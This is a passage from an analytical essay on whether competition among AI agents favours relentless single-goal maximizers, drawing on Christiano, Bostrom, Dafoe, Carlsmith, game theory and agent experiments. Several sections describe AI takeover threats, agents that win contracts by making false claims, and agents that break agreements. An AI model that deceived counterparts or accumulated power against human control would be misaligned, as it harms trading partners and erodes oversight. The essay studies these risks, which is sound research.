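A defender of the selection argument could reply that the 80/20 lineage is also a maximizer, because it maximizes the expected logarithm of its growth. Brennan and colleagues agree that optimization produces both the lineage's mixture and a single copy's preference for the task, though with different objectives and units of selection. A coherent maximizer that cared only about its lineage's long-run growth, and could decide for all its copies at once, would choose the same 80/20 mixture. Shared risk therefore selects against agents that maximize their own chance of success, but not against those that maximize their lineage's growth.

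This reply is correct, but it supports little of the original argument, which was a worry about what the agents want. Like Friedman's claim about firms, it implies only that the survivors behave as if they maximized something. Some copies might withhold the document because they value privacy and others might send it because they want to be useful, without any of them caring about growth. This as-if description is more informative than Shah's point that any behavior maximizes some function, since it predicts an 80/20 mixture and rules out 90/10. But the prediction comes from what the environment rewards, and it would be the same whatever the agents wanted.

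A better version of the reply is that agents that aim at growth could adapt faster than agents that only behave as if they did. Suppose a new regulator starts to reward conduct in half of all generations instead of a fifth. A lineage with a fixed 80/20 mixture would fall behind the best possible lineage by about 20 per cent a generation until it changed. An agent that cared about growth and read the regulator's announcement could change at once. It would be more cautious than maximizers are usually imagined to be, because it would never stake everything on one action that might fail. But it would also pursue growth relentlessly, because the logarithm keeps rising no matter how much growth the agent has already achieved.

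This advantage exists only if the agents have to adapt on their own. A developer who read the same announcement could rewrite the agents' prompts that afternoon, and the lineage would adapt just as quickly without any of its members aiming to grow. So agents that aim to grow would have their largest advantage in an open environment where nobody manages the lineage, or where conditions change faster than people can respond.

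## Copying the winner's strategy while keeping other values

An agent can pursue growth as a means to some other goal. Suppose one AI agent wants to make paperclips and another wants to restore rainforests. If both are patient, they may spend the next fifty years earning money, buying computers and protecting what they own before one buys wire and the other buys seedlings. During those fifty years they behave identically, so competition can't favor either.

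If capable agents behave like this, competition determines how they act but not what they ultimately value. This is one of the most important replies to the selection argument. Its main weakness is that agents can't postpone acting on some values for fifty years.

### Gather now, spend later

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that evolution favors patience rather than selfishness as such. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and acquire resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. But patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future put more effort into shaping it. Christiano thought people's long-term preferences resemble the moral views they profess, so he expected the future to be more altruistic than the present.

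In the past, competition has selected for values as well as strategies, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals don't plan for distant goals, so evolution gave them drives, such as hunger, that lead them to reproduce anyway. Humans plan better, but they can't reliably pass on their values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation's aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. Neither explanation would apply to machines that planned far ahead and copied themselves accurately.

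Six years later, Christiano named the idea and stated it more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it.

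Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups with 1 per cent each, and every group could do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties should expect to end up with the same share, so humans together should expect to keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. Copying the AI's strategy protects common values better than rare ones, because some strategies, such as working mainly with people who share your values, succeed only if there are enough such people.

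Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that humans might not be able to build AI that pursues their goals, in which case they couldn't copy a strategy that depends on such an AI.

### Values that can't wait

The rainforest agent loses nothing by planting its trees later, but an agent that refuses to lie to suppliers can't postpone being honest. Each time it declines to lie, it gives up the better price that its rivals get by lying. An agent has the same problem if it cares about how it treats people now, or if its user wants help this afternoon.

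Strategy-stealing therefore helps distant goals survive competition, but it does little to protect side constraints, such as a refusal to cheat. While they gathered resources, the surviving agents would all behave much like maximizers of wealth and power, whatever they planned to do afterwards. If the rainforest agent cheated a supplier in year ten, its later work for the rainforest would do little for that supplier.

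The reply also depends on agents being able to plan over decades, and that ability might favor coherent agents over contextual ones. Suppose an agent trades shrewdly at work but gives generously whenever it reads an appeal for help. If it gives away 3 per cent of its resources each year, after fifty years it will have about 22 per cent as much as an otherwise identical agent that waited to give. Competition would favor agents whose long-term plans can override whichever value is active at the moment.

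However, an agent doesn't need a single goal to save. A university endowment can save for decades to fund scholarships, libraries and medical research without a formula for comparing them. It needs a rule about how much to spend each year, and trustees who keep to it. An agent with several goals could follow a similar rule, so the need to save favors self-control rather than a single goal.

People may be worse than their AIs at copying a winning strategy while keeping their own values. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and will lose ground to an AI that plans for the long term. Christiano answered that he meant broad preferences, such as making money while the user stays in control of the company, and that the AI could work out for itself how to satisfy them. But he also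 worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and that no clever strategy would then get them back.

### Agents that enjoy their lives

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) considers what competition might do to agents that don't wait to pursue their other values. He contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and spend some of their resources on things like humor, love, art and games, with agents that do only what maximizes their fitness. He describes two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose.

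In one scenario, people upload their minds to computers and then start to buy mental work from specialists. An upload might rent one module for arithmetic, another for putting its thoughts into words and a third for making decisions about its life. Uploads that do all their own mental work are less efficient, so they gradually lose out to the ones that don't. Eventually there may be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work.

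Bostrom claims that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will lead to something better than these outcomes, but he doesn't predict either one. The outsourcing scenario also fits poorly with the prediction that single-goal agents will win, because its winners might be shifting collections of rented modules that hardly count as agents.

Eudaemonic agents could lose everything, or they could survive and control a shrinking share of the world. For example, if they start with half of all resources and their holdings grow by 2 per cent a year while those of fitness-maximizers grow by 4 per cent, after a century they will be seven times as rich but own only about an eighth of the total. Bostrom calls even this a disaster, because the maximizers would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

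Bostrom also considers whether the eudaemonic agents could invest now and enjoy themselves later, which amounts to strategy-stealing. He gives three reasons to doubt it. Fitness-maximizers might take the savings, by force or by influencing legislation, and would in any case reach unclaimed resources in space first. The savers' values might change before they spent their savings. And if a million people want there to be happy beings in the distant future, each has a reason to leave the saving to the others.

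The last problem is much smaller for one large agent than for a group of many. The first problem depends on when it becomes safe to stop saving. The rainforest agent can safely plant its trees if competition ends with secure borders and nothing left to claim. If competition never ends, planting will always put it slightly behind its rivals, and it may have to save forever.

Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading toward a bad outcome, only a "singleton" could change its course. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance. With no rivals to outcompete it, it could tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic agents. He accepts that a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent.

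### Value erosion

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, called the general process "value erosion". Developers in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety if safety slows them down, and Dafoe pointed out that they have the same reason to sacrifice anything else people value that reduces performance. He gave privacy and relative equality as examples of values already under pressure from global competition. In a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) added that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

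Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses the much older case of farming. Farming produces more calories from each piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew faster and could outfight their neighbors. They spread over almost all of the Earth's land, even though farming brought more infectious disease, slavery and a life further from nature. The hunter-gatherers could have copied the winning strategy by taking up farming, but they couldn't have farmed for a few thousand years and kept their way of life, which was what they stood to lose.

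A common objection is that technology and competition have been good for people over the long run. Dafoe replies that life didn't obviously improve after the invention of farming. It did improve after the industrial revolution, but perhaps only because machines made human labor more valuable and states needed educated, free and supportive citizens to become rich and powerful. If AI replaces workers and governments no longer need their citizens' support, those reasons disappear. Two revolutions are a small sample, but they suggest that competition benefits people when people are productive, and we shouldn't count on that continuing.

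Value erosion removes only what is costly. An agent whose fondness for puns never slows it down could keep making them forever.

### Races that everyone regrets

In the 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith argues that writers on this subject often confuse two problems. One is a race that everyone involved wants to escape. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, and colonists who burn most of their resources rushing to claim the universe would all prefer to go slower. A credible agreement could end these races, and better technology might make such agreements easier.

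An agreement doesn't help when good values are a disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer would sign a treaty against burning galaxies to expand faster, but a locust-like agent, which wants growth for its own sake, would refuse. It also likes building weapons, so nobody can persuade it to avoid an arms race.

Christiano and Carlsmith describe several other advantages that are hard to copy:

| Advantage | Why others may be unable to copy it |
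|---|---|
| Threatening to release a plague | Humans would die and machines would not |
| Spreading a simple ideology | Subtle values may be harder to persuade people of |
| Threatening to destroy the world unless a 1 per cent minority gets half of it | The other 99 per cent care too much about the world to threaten it |
| Using exploitation or tyranny | These methods are bad in themselves for anyone who cares about suffering |
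| Not stopping to reflect | Careful agents need time to find out what they really want |

Timing can also prevent strategy-stealing. If the winning strategy is to strike first and without warning, the victim learns about it too late to copy it.

Most of these advantages come from lacking things like a fragile body, scruples or doubts. They are better evidence that competition favors relentlessness than that it favors coherence. The threat to destroy the world is a partial exception, because an agent that cares about only one thing gives its enemies little else to threaten. That could help it in a hostile negotiation, although few others would want to depend on its promises.

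In response to audience questions, Carlsmith conceded that it is slightly unfair to choose the rival from all conceivable value systems, since we could invent values that beat almost any others. Whether good values lose in practice depends on which rivals actually appear. Carlsmith also said he expects some pressure toward the locusts' values, because an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that treats it as a means.

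The other concession was that competitiveness can't be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, competition could continue indefinitely without any one set of values dominating.

### If defense is easier than attack

How much locust-like agents would gain depends on whether they can take what others hold. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent. On this view, completely unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about the military balance in space.

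Easy defense would help agents with good values keep their galaxies, but it would also help locusts keep any galaxy they reached first. A spacecraft at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light crosses a billion light-years about nine million years sooner than one at 99 per cent. So if burning a galaxy adds even that much speed, the locusts could claim most of the distant universe and then defend it easily. They would gain little only if defense is easy and spacecraft that use few resources are about as fast as those that use many.

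The same reader named two other dangers. A race to launch early would disadvantage people who want to think first. And an agent with very few resources could ruin the universe for everyone if it could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached.

### The cost of keeping values stable

One item on Carlsmith's list is also a threat to the paperclip maximizer. Some agents may not mind if their successors have different goals, so they save the resources that other agents, including the paperclip maximizer, use to prevent this.

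Keeping its values unchanged could take an agent a lot of time and effort. An agent in a fast-moving competition has to redesign itself, learn, send copies to distant places and build successors more capable than itself. Any of these could change its values or produce a successor with different ones. An agent that wants only paperclips has to check each change carefully, because a successor that wants something else has no value to it, however capable. An agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip these checks.

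Suppose two lineages start with equal resources. The careful lineage spends 2 per cent of its resources in each generation on checking that its successors keep the original goal, and they all do. The careless lineage checks nothing, and in each generation 5 per cent of the successors that still have the goal lose it. If the lineages are otherwise equally productive, after 100 generations the careful lineage will have about 12 per cent of all resources and the careless lineage about 88 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent of the careless lineage's members will still have the original goal. An agent that cared about the goal would still be right to check, because checking leaves the goal with about 22 times the resources it would otherwise have had.

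If this argument is right, competition would displace fixed-goal maximizers rather than produce them. That would also be bad for people, who may hope to have a loyal AI gather resources now and hand them over later. The AI would have to stay loyal through an enormous number of changes while competing with agents that didn't have to.

A lineage can also be too careless, because successors that hardly resemble their predecessors won't inherit the habits that made it successful. So we should expect selection to favor an intermediate amount of stability. Carelessness probably helps most when there are plenty of unclaimed resources and the fastest agents get them. Britain, for example, lost its American colonies but spread its language and law much further than it could have by founding only colonies that were sure to stay loyal. Once every resource has an owner, there is less to gain by rushing.

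### Exact copies and new designs

One objection is that software doesn't have this problem, since a computer can copy an AI's goals exactly. Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could make copying errors negligible. Christiano expects value drift between generations to matter less once machines make most decisions, because replacing one generation with another will be optional.

But a lineage that only made exact copies of itself would keep its goal perfectly without improving, so it would fall further behind its competitors each year. Bostrom notes that values could shift when agents learn, gain new abilities or combine modules from different minds, and that preventing this completely might require a society in which nothing changes.

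As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that before changing itself, an agent could appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. This would take less work than proving in advance that the change is safe, but the copy has to understand a successor that may be more capable than it is, and the successor mustn't be able to stop the copy from reversing the change.

The objection does show that an agent has to check each new design only once, however many copies it then runs. Suppose two lineages each need 26 weeks to develop a new design, and one of them spends another two weeks checking each design's values. In seven years the careful lineage will produce 13 designs and the careless one 14. If every design is 50 per cent more productive than the one before, the careless lineage will then be 50 per cent more productive than its rival. If designs improve by only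 1 per cent at a time, its lead will be 1 per cent, and luck could easily outweigh it.

Careless lineages have disadvantages too. A test that reveals a change in values may also reveal faults that would lose customers, so some of the checking helps a lineage compete. Successors with different goals may also turn against each other, as the copies of Claude did when Anthropic gave them conflicting assignments. These problems could easily hurt a lineage more than a two-week delay would.

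Keeping its values stable therefore holds an agent back most while designs are improving quickly, and might barely hold it back if technology ever stopped improving. A fixed-goal maximizer that survived until then could copy itself exactly from that point on. Carlsmith doubts we can assume that progress will ever stop.

Even during rapid change, the effort of keeping goals stable is more of a disadvantage for narrow goals than for single ones. An agent could have the single goal of making its lineage as powerful as possible, whatever its descendants wanted. It would be coherent and relentless, and it wouldn't have to check its descendants' values. It would resemble Carlsmith's locusts much more than a paperclip maximizer. But a lineage of agents with many contextual values could also avoid this checking, as long as they were willing to raise capable successors without insisting that the successors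 share all their values, as human parents have long done.

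## Commitment, cooperation and plural values as advantages

An agent that refuses to lie gives up what it could have gained by lying, but it may also get offers that a liar would never receive, because people and other agents act on what they expect it to do. If they can tell in advance that it will keep its word, it may gain more from honesty than it loses. This is the best reason to think that flexible agents with several values could beat agents that maximize a single goal.

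### The value of a known promise

Suppose a supplier can lend an AI trading agent $10 worth of goods. The agent can sell the goods for $30, and it promises to pay the supplier half. No court will enforce the promise, and the two will never deal with each other again. An agent that keeps promises for their own sake pays $15 and keeps $15. An agent that maximizes its own earnings would keep the whole $30, so a supplier who knows this won't lend it anything, and it earns nothing.

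This advantage disappears if suppliers can't tell the two kinds of agent apart. A supplier gets $15 back from a promise-keeper and nothing from a maximizer, so lending is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of agents keep their promises. Above that share, maximizers earn $30 a deal and promise-keepers earn $15, so maximizers spread. Once the share of promise-keepers falls below two-thirds, suppliers stop lending and both kinds earn nothing.

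Keeping promises is a side constraint, so the example counts against the prediction that relentless agents win. An agent that keeps its promises could still be coherent, because it could have one consistent ranking that puts every outcome with a broken promise at the bottom.

### Managers who value sales

Commitment can also reward aggression. In the 1980s John Vickers and other economists studied firms whose owners want profit but give their managers a different goal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyzed the contracts that competing owners would write, and Rtischev (2012), in *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit*, reduced the argument to a simple case. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how many units to make. Every extra unit lowers the price by $1. If the price would exceed the cost of a unit by $12 when output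 is close to zero, then:

profit = own output × (12 − total output)

If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns $16. If one owner instead publicly tells its manager to count each unit sold as worth $3 on top of the profit, that manager makes 6 units. The rival still maximizes profit, and its best response is to cut its output to 3. The first firm then earns $18 and the rival earns $9.

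The rival's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their best instruction, each tells its manager to add $2.40 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns about $11.50. Both owners would earn more if they both kept managers who maximize profit, but an owner who went back alone would earn only about $10.20.

Competition between these owners eliminates managers who care only about profit. The managers who replace them are no kinder to rivals and just as coherent, since profit plus a fixed amount per unit is still one quantity to maximize. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners do the opposite and reward managers for less than the full profit on extra sales. Sklivas (1987) found that firms competing on price behave more like a cartel, while firms competing on quantity compete more fiercely. So competition can favor a gentler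 manager, but customers then pay higher prices.

Rtischev also describes a result more favorable to plural values. In a 1993 model by the economist Alan Blinder, a firm that cares about its employees' welfare as well as profit behaves like one that maximizes revenue, which gives it an advantage over a firm that cares only about profit. Rtischev found that this advantage depends on the firms' costs. When costs are high, both firms do best by pursuing only profit.

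The owner of an AI agent can get the same effect by misinforming the agent. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyzed this kind of market with software agents that learn from repeated play. Each agent tries to maximize profit based on the production cost its owner reports. If one owner understates the cost, that owner's agent produces too much, and the rival's agent learns to produce less in response. On the scale used above, an owner who misreports alone again earns $18, and if both misreport, each again earns about $11.50. In a different game, both owners did better by misreporting than they would have by reporting honestly.

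These owners don't have to publish their agents' instructions, because the rival's agent responds to what it observes in the market. Repeated play can therefore partly replace a public commitment. Each agent still maximizes a single goal, but its owner doesn't share that goal.

### Why small distortions usually pay

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that the duopoly is a typical case. Suppose a manager overvalues each unit by only 30 cents, and so makes 4.2 units instead of 4. The rival responds by cutting its output from 4 units to 3.9, and the firm's profit rises by 38 cents. If the rival had kept making 4 units, the firm's profit would have fallen by 4 cents.

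When a player is near its best choice, a small change in what it does barely lowers its own payoff but usually has a comparatively large effect on other players. Heifetz and colleagues showed that in almost every game of the kind they study, some amount of almost any type of distortion, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, leaves the player better off. Selection that rewards higher payoffs therefore won't produce a population of pure payoff maximizers.

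This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's claim that fitness maximizers would outcompete agents that value anything else. It is much weaker support for good values, because the distortion that helps an agent compete may be a bad one. In the duopoly, a slightly spiteful manager does better than a slightly altruistic one, since a manager who wants the rival to lose money produces more. The players in the theorem also maximize their distorted goals with perfect consistency. The theorem covers games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts. It assumes that players can see each other's preferences, although Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which the result still holds with some noise.

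### Can AI agents check each other's values?

Hidden values can't influence what anyone else does, so they can only reduce their owner's material payoff. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analyzed this problem in 2007. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarize this line of research as finding that evolution weakly favors people who maximize their own material payoffs when people meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences.

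The quality of the information may matter more than its frequency. Dekel and his co-authors found that some otherwise stable outcomes can break down if players even very rarely receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that when the signal is almost uninformative, any outcome in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone remains stable, however frequent the signal is. So a thorough inspection before one deal in a hundred might change agents' behavior more than a vague hint before every deal.

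AI agents already disclose some things about themselves. Ao and Wu describe the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do. Even if a firm's trading partners knew for certain which model its agent used, the firm could show them one prompt and run another.

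In principle, software can be much more transparent than people. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. An extra space in the code would prevent cooperation, but later researchers developed programs that simulate each other instead of comparing text. Simulating a large model is harder, since the simulator needs the model's weights, prompt and memory, and must keep the model from noticing the simulation.

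A limit on what an agent can do is easier to verify than what the agent wants. Money in escrow, for example, protects a supplier whatever the agent's values are. Handing a decision to an agent can itself be a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegation stopped people from changing course mid-game in response to what others did. But the review notes that delegation can also lead to more selfish behavior and even cheating, so the effect of delegation depends on what people ask their agents to do.

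### When a visible constraint attracts exploiters

In Ao and Wu's model, a commitment can backfire even when everyone can see it. People play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but don't want to cooperate alone. Each person chooses between a "moral AI" that can't cheat and an unconstrained one, and sees which kind the other person has chosen.

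In an example with an extra satisfaction of 3, conditional cooperators risk cooperating without AI only if they make up at least half the population. With moral AI available, some of them commit to cooperation once they make up more than a sixth. Between those two shares, moral AI produces cooperation that wouldn't otherwise happen.

It also gives selfish people someone to exploit. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of them choose the moral AI. Selfish people earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators earn about 1.2. The selfish group grows at the cooperators' expense until cooperators make up a sixth of the population, and by then nobody chooses the moral AI. The model describes how people's preferences evolve, but agents that always cooperate would be just as easy to exploit.

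The promise-keeping trader avoids this problem because it acts after the supplier has trusted it. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides act at once, so a committed cooperator needs another protection. In Ao and Wu's model, players can see which AI a person uses and refuse to deal with that person. If moral AI users refuse to deal with everyone else, selfish people have to adopt the moral AI too, and everyone earns 3. However, the model also has equilibria with refusal in which selfish people still do better. An agent with firm constraints therefore competes best when it can also choose its partners.

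### Hawks, doves and flexible agents

Even without commitment, relentless agents can lose their advantage as they spread, like the hagglers in the earlier example. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and their standard example is a contest between "hawks" and "doves". Suppose pairs of AI agents compete for contracts worth $40. Two doves share a contract and get $20 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole contract. Two hawks go to court, where each has an even chance of winning the $40 or losing $100, so each loses $30 on average.

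| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33 | $18 |
| 40% | $12 | $12 |
| 70% | −$9 | $6 |

Hawks spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawks. At that point every agent earns less than the $20 it would earn if they were all doves.

An agent whose behavior depends on context can do better than a hawk or a dove. Suppose it fights if it bid for the contract first and gives way if it bid second. If each agent is equally likely to bid first, two agents with this rule earn $20 each on average and never go to court. A hawk that enters a population of such agents earns only $5 on average, because half the time its opponent bid first and will fight. A dove earns $10 on average, so neither can spread.

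This is a good example of behavior that adapts to context winning a contest, but a coherent maximizer that understood the situation would follow the same rule. The example is therefore evidence that flexibility is more competitive than relentless aggression, but not that having several values is more competitive than having one.

### When competition produces cooperative values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a broader case in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego, arguing that intense competition produced human values. He was replying to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which had warned of what Dafoe called value erosion. He argued that evolution favored affection and friendship because groups whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. It also favored anger, which leads people to punish cheats.

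Millidge's other example is plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so species specialize, and each species creates opportunities for new ones. If one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it. Variety can also protect a population against shared shocks. Plankton are therefore evidence against a single winning type, but not evidence that each winner will have many values, since a varied population can consist of very simple members.

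Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, one of which is that agents have roughly similar power. An agent with 30 per cent of all resources has to worry about an alliance of the others, but an agent with 60 per cent may not. AI could widen the gaps in power until alliances stop working. Millidge points out, though, that it is much harder for an agent to be stronger than all the others combined than to be stronger than any one of them.

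Agents also need to meet repeatedly and remember what happened. With Ao and Wu's payoffs, an agent that cheats might earn 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because its partner stops cooperating. An agent that cooperates earns 3 every round. Cooperating earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. Millidge expects AI agents to have better memories and longer futures than people, which should help. But an agent's reputation is useful only if it stays attached to the agent. Agents in some business simulations break agreements, and a firm whose agent had done so could relaunch it under a new name.

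Agents also need something to gain from cooperating. Millidge notes that an agent obsessed with paperclips and another with staplers may have less to trade than two people who care about many things. If both agents want all of the same steel, any extra ton for one is a ton less for the other. Agents with plural values could trade steel for other things they care about, so they can make bargains that single-goal agents can't. The single-goal agents' disadvantage is smaller if they own different resources, such as a mine and a factory, since both could then produce more by trading.

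### Rules as a saving in computation

The last of these conditions is limited computing power. Millidge thinks a rule such as "do not steal" summarizes a complicated calculation. Theft usually provokes retaliation, and working out the exceptions takes too much effort, so people learn to value honesty instead.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deals a day, and in 1 per cent of them it could cheat safely and gain $50. If it costs $1 per deal to work out which ones are safe, the agent would spend $10,000 to gain $5,000, so an agent that never cheats does better. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the calculating agent spends $1,000 and comes out $4,000 ahead. Cheaper computation could therefore reduce the advantage of following rules, unless the potential victims also use it to detect cheating.

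Even if the calculation took no effort, a rule could still be useful as a commitment. The supplier in the first example refuses to lend to an agent that will calculate whether to pay, but an agent that visibly never makes this calculation can get the goods.

Millidge also considers AI agents that could monitor each other perfectly. They might cooperate more than people do, but values that exist to prevent cheating would no longer have a purpose. Agents might also merge, as Wei Dai suggested, and theories about cooperation between separate agents would then no longer apply.

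### Could a maximizer just cooperate?

In the online discussion of the keynote, one participant objected that a capable AI doesn't need to value friendship to get its benefits. It can work out that friendly behavior is useful, and stop when it no longer is. The participant compared this to using a particular kind of appointment calendar, which a person will drop as soon as a better one comes along. People update thousands of such habits without being exceptionally clever. On this view, competition may reward cooperation without producing agents that care about their partners.

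This reply works well when agents deal with each other often and the stakes are steady. A maximizer and a sincere cooperator will then behave alike, so selection favors neither. They differ when the stakes suddenly rise. A maximizer might repay a thousand $15 debts and then default on a $1 million loan. A lender who understands this will refuse the maximizer the large loan, but may grant it to a sincere cooperator if the lender can recognize its sincerity.

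The maximizer can reduce this disadvantage by binding itself to its promises. In the supplier example, it gains $15 by breaking its promise, so it will pay if cheating would lose it a $16 deposit. If the deposit costs $1.50 to arrange, the maximizer earns $13.50 from the deal, and the promise-keeper's advantage falls from $15 to $1.50. But deposits work only when an outsider can tell whether the agent broke its promise. An outsider can easily check whether the agent paid $15, but will find it hard to check whether it gave honest advice or tried its best. Sincere values should therefore be most useful in work that is hard to specify in a contract.

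A maximizer could go further and rewrite itself as an agent that really keeps its promises, but then it would no longer be relentless. It could also delegate, as the owners in the duopoly do, by keeping control of the profits and sending a promise-keeping agent to negotiate. Competition could then fill markets with trustworthy agents that work for relentless owners. But the supplier would have no reason to trust such an agent unless the arrangement prevented the owner from replacing it before it was due to keep its promise.

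Several participants in the discussion, like Hendrycks, doubted that cooperation among AI agents would extend to people. One noted that humans have treated other species far worse than they have treated other humans of similar power.

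## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which AI agents compete for points, contracts or customers. Most of these experiments record only what agents do to win. The selection argument requires that winners leave successors, which happens in very few of the experiments.

### Evolving prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment with inheritance. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable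 survivors as a parent. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a variation of the parent's prompt for a new agent. This procedure meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

The researchers ran two markets ten times each. In the accuracy market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, they lost nothing for wrong answers but lost one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Nobody told the agents these rules, and they had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't work out what each market rewarded.

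By the last round, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the accuracy market and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the token market. Both changes follow from how the agents are paid. In the accuracy market, an agent has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and one that is right 37 per cent of the time typically lasts about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. Agents in the accuracy market ended up using 443 tokens on average, which would have bankrupted them in three rounds in the token market. One surviving prompt from the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and one from the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

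These changes could have come partly from the rewriting, since a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to vary it in one direction. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third, neutral condition ten times, with no payments and with two agents replaced at random each round. Accuracy in these runs rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that Sonnet 4.6 tends to make prompts more thorough. Final accuracy was 27 percentage points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, and 57 points lower in the token market. Measured from the starting accuracy instead, the accuracy market gained 57 points and the token market lost 27.

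Selection among prompts was also fast. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Short answers had a very large advantage because agents that wrote long ones soon went bankrupt.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. Biologists call characteristics that vary together correlated traits. Relentlessness could spread without being useful if it usually came with something useful, such as persistence in negotiations. A side constraint could spread in the same way, since a prompt that makes an agent careful about the law might also make it careful about its accounts.

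The experiment can't show whether competition favors agents with a single goal, because an agent that solves one sum and remembers nothing has hardly any opportunity to be coherent or relentless. The winners in the token market were those that did as little as possible. That market also had no customers who checked the answers. Such customers would quickly have dropped a service that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone verifies their work, but point out that in many areas nobody can or does.

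In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents that did know the rules play a donor game, in which one player can give up resources to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before choosing a strategy. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents. The experiment had no comparison in which survival was independent of score, and Vallinder and Hughes noted that the changes might come from the way each model writes new strategies.

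### Adaptation without a population

An agent can also adapt to competition by rewriting its own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each of the two bidders had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o played the client, which chose a winner based only on what the bidders said. A second GPT-4o agent saw everything and counted the false claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

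When agents had permission to deceive, this single rewrite raised the win rate of the Chinese model Qwen3-Max from 12 to 56 per cent. The model also made more false claims than before. Ying and colleagues report that agents drifted towards deception even when they weren't guided towards it, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new scenarios much better than honest ones. They conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

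In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread in a population that uses it. The experiment can't show that a strategy is stable in this sense, because it had no population and only one round of rewriting. It also started with few honest agents. Before any rewriting, and with instructions that didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions.

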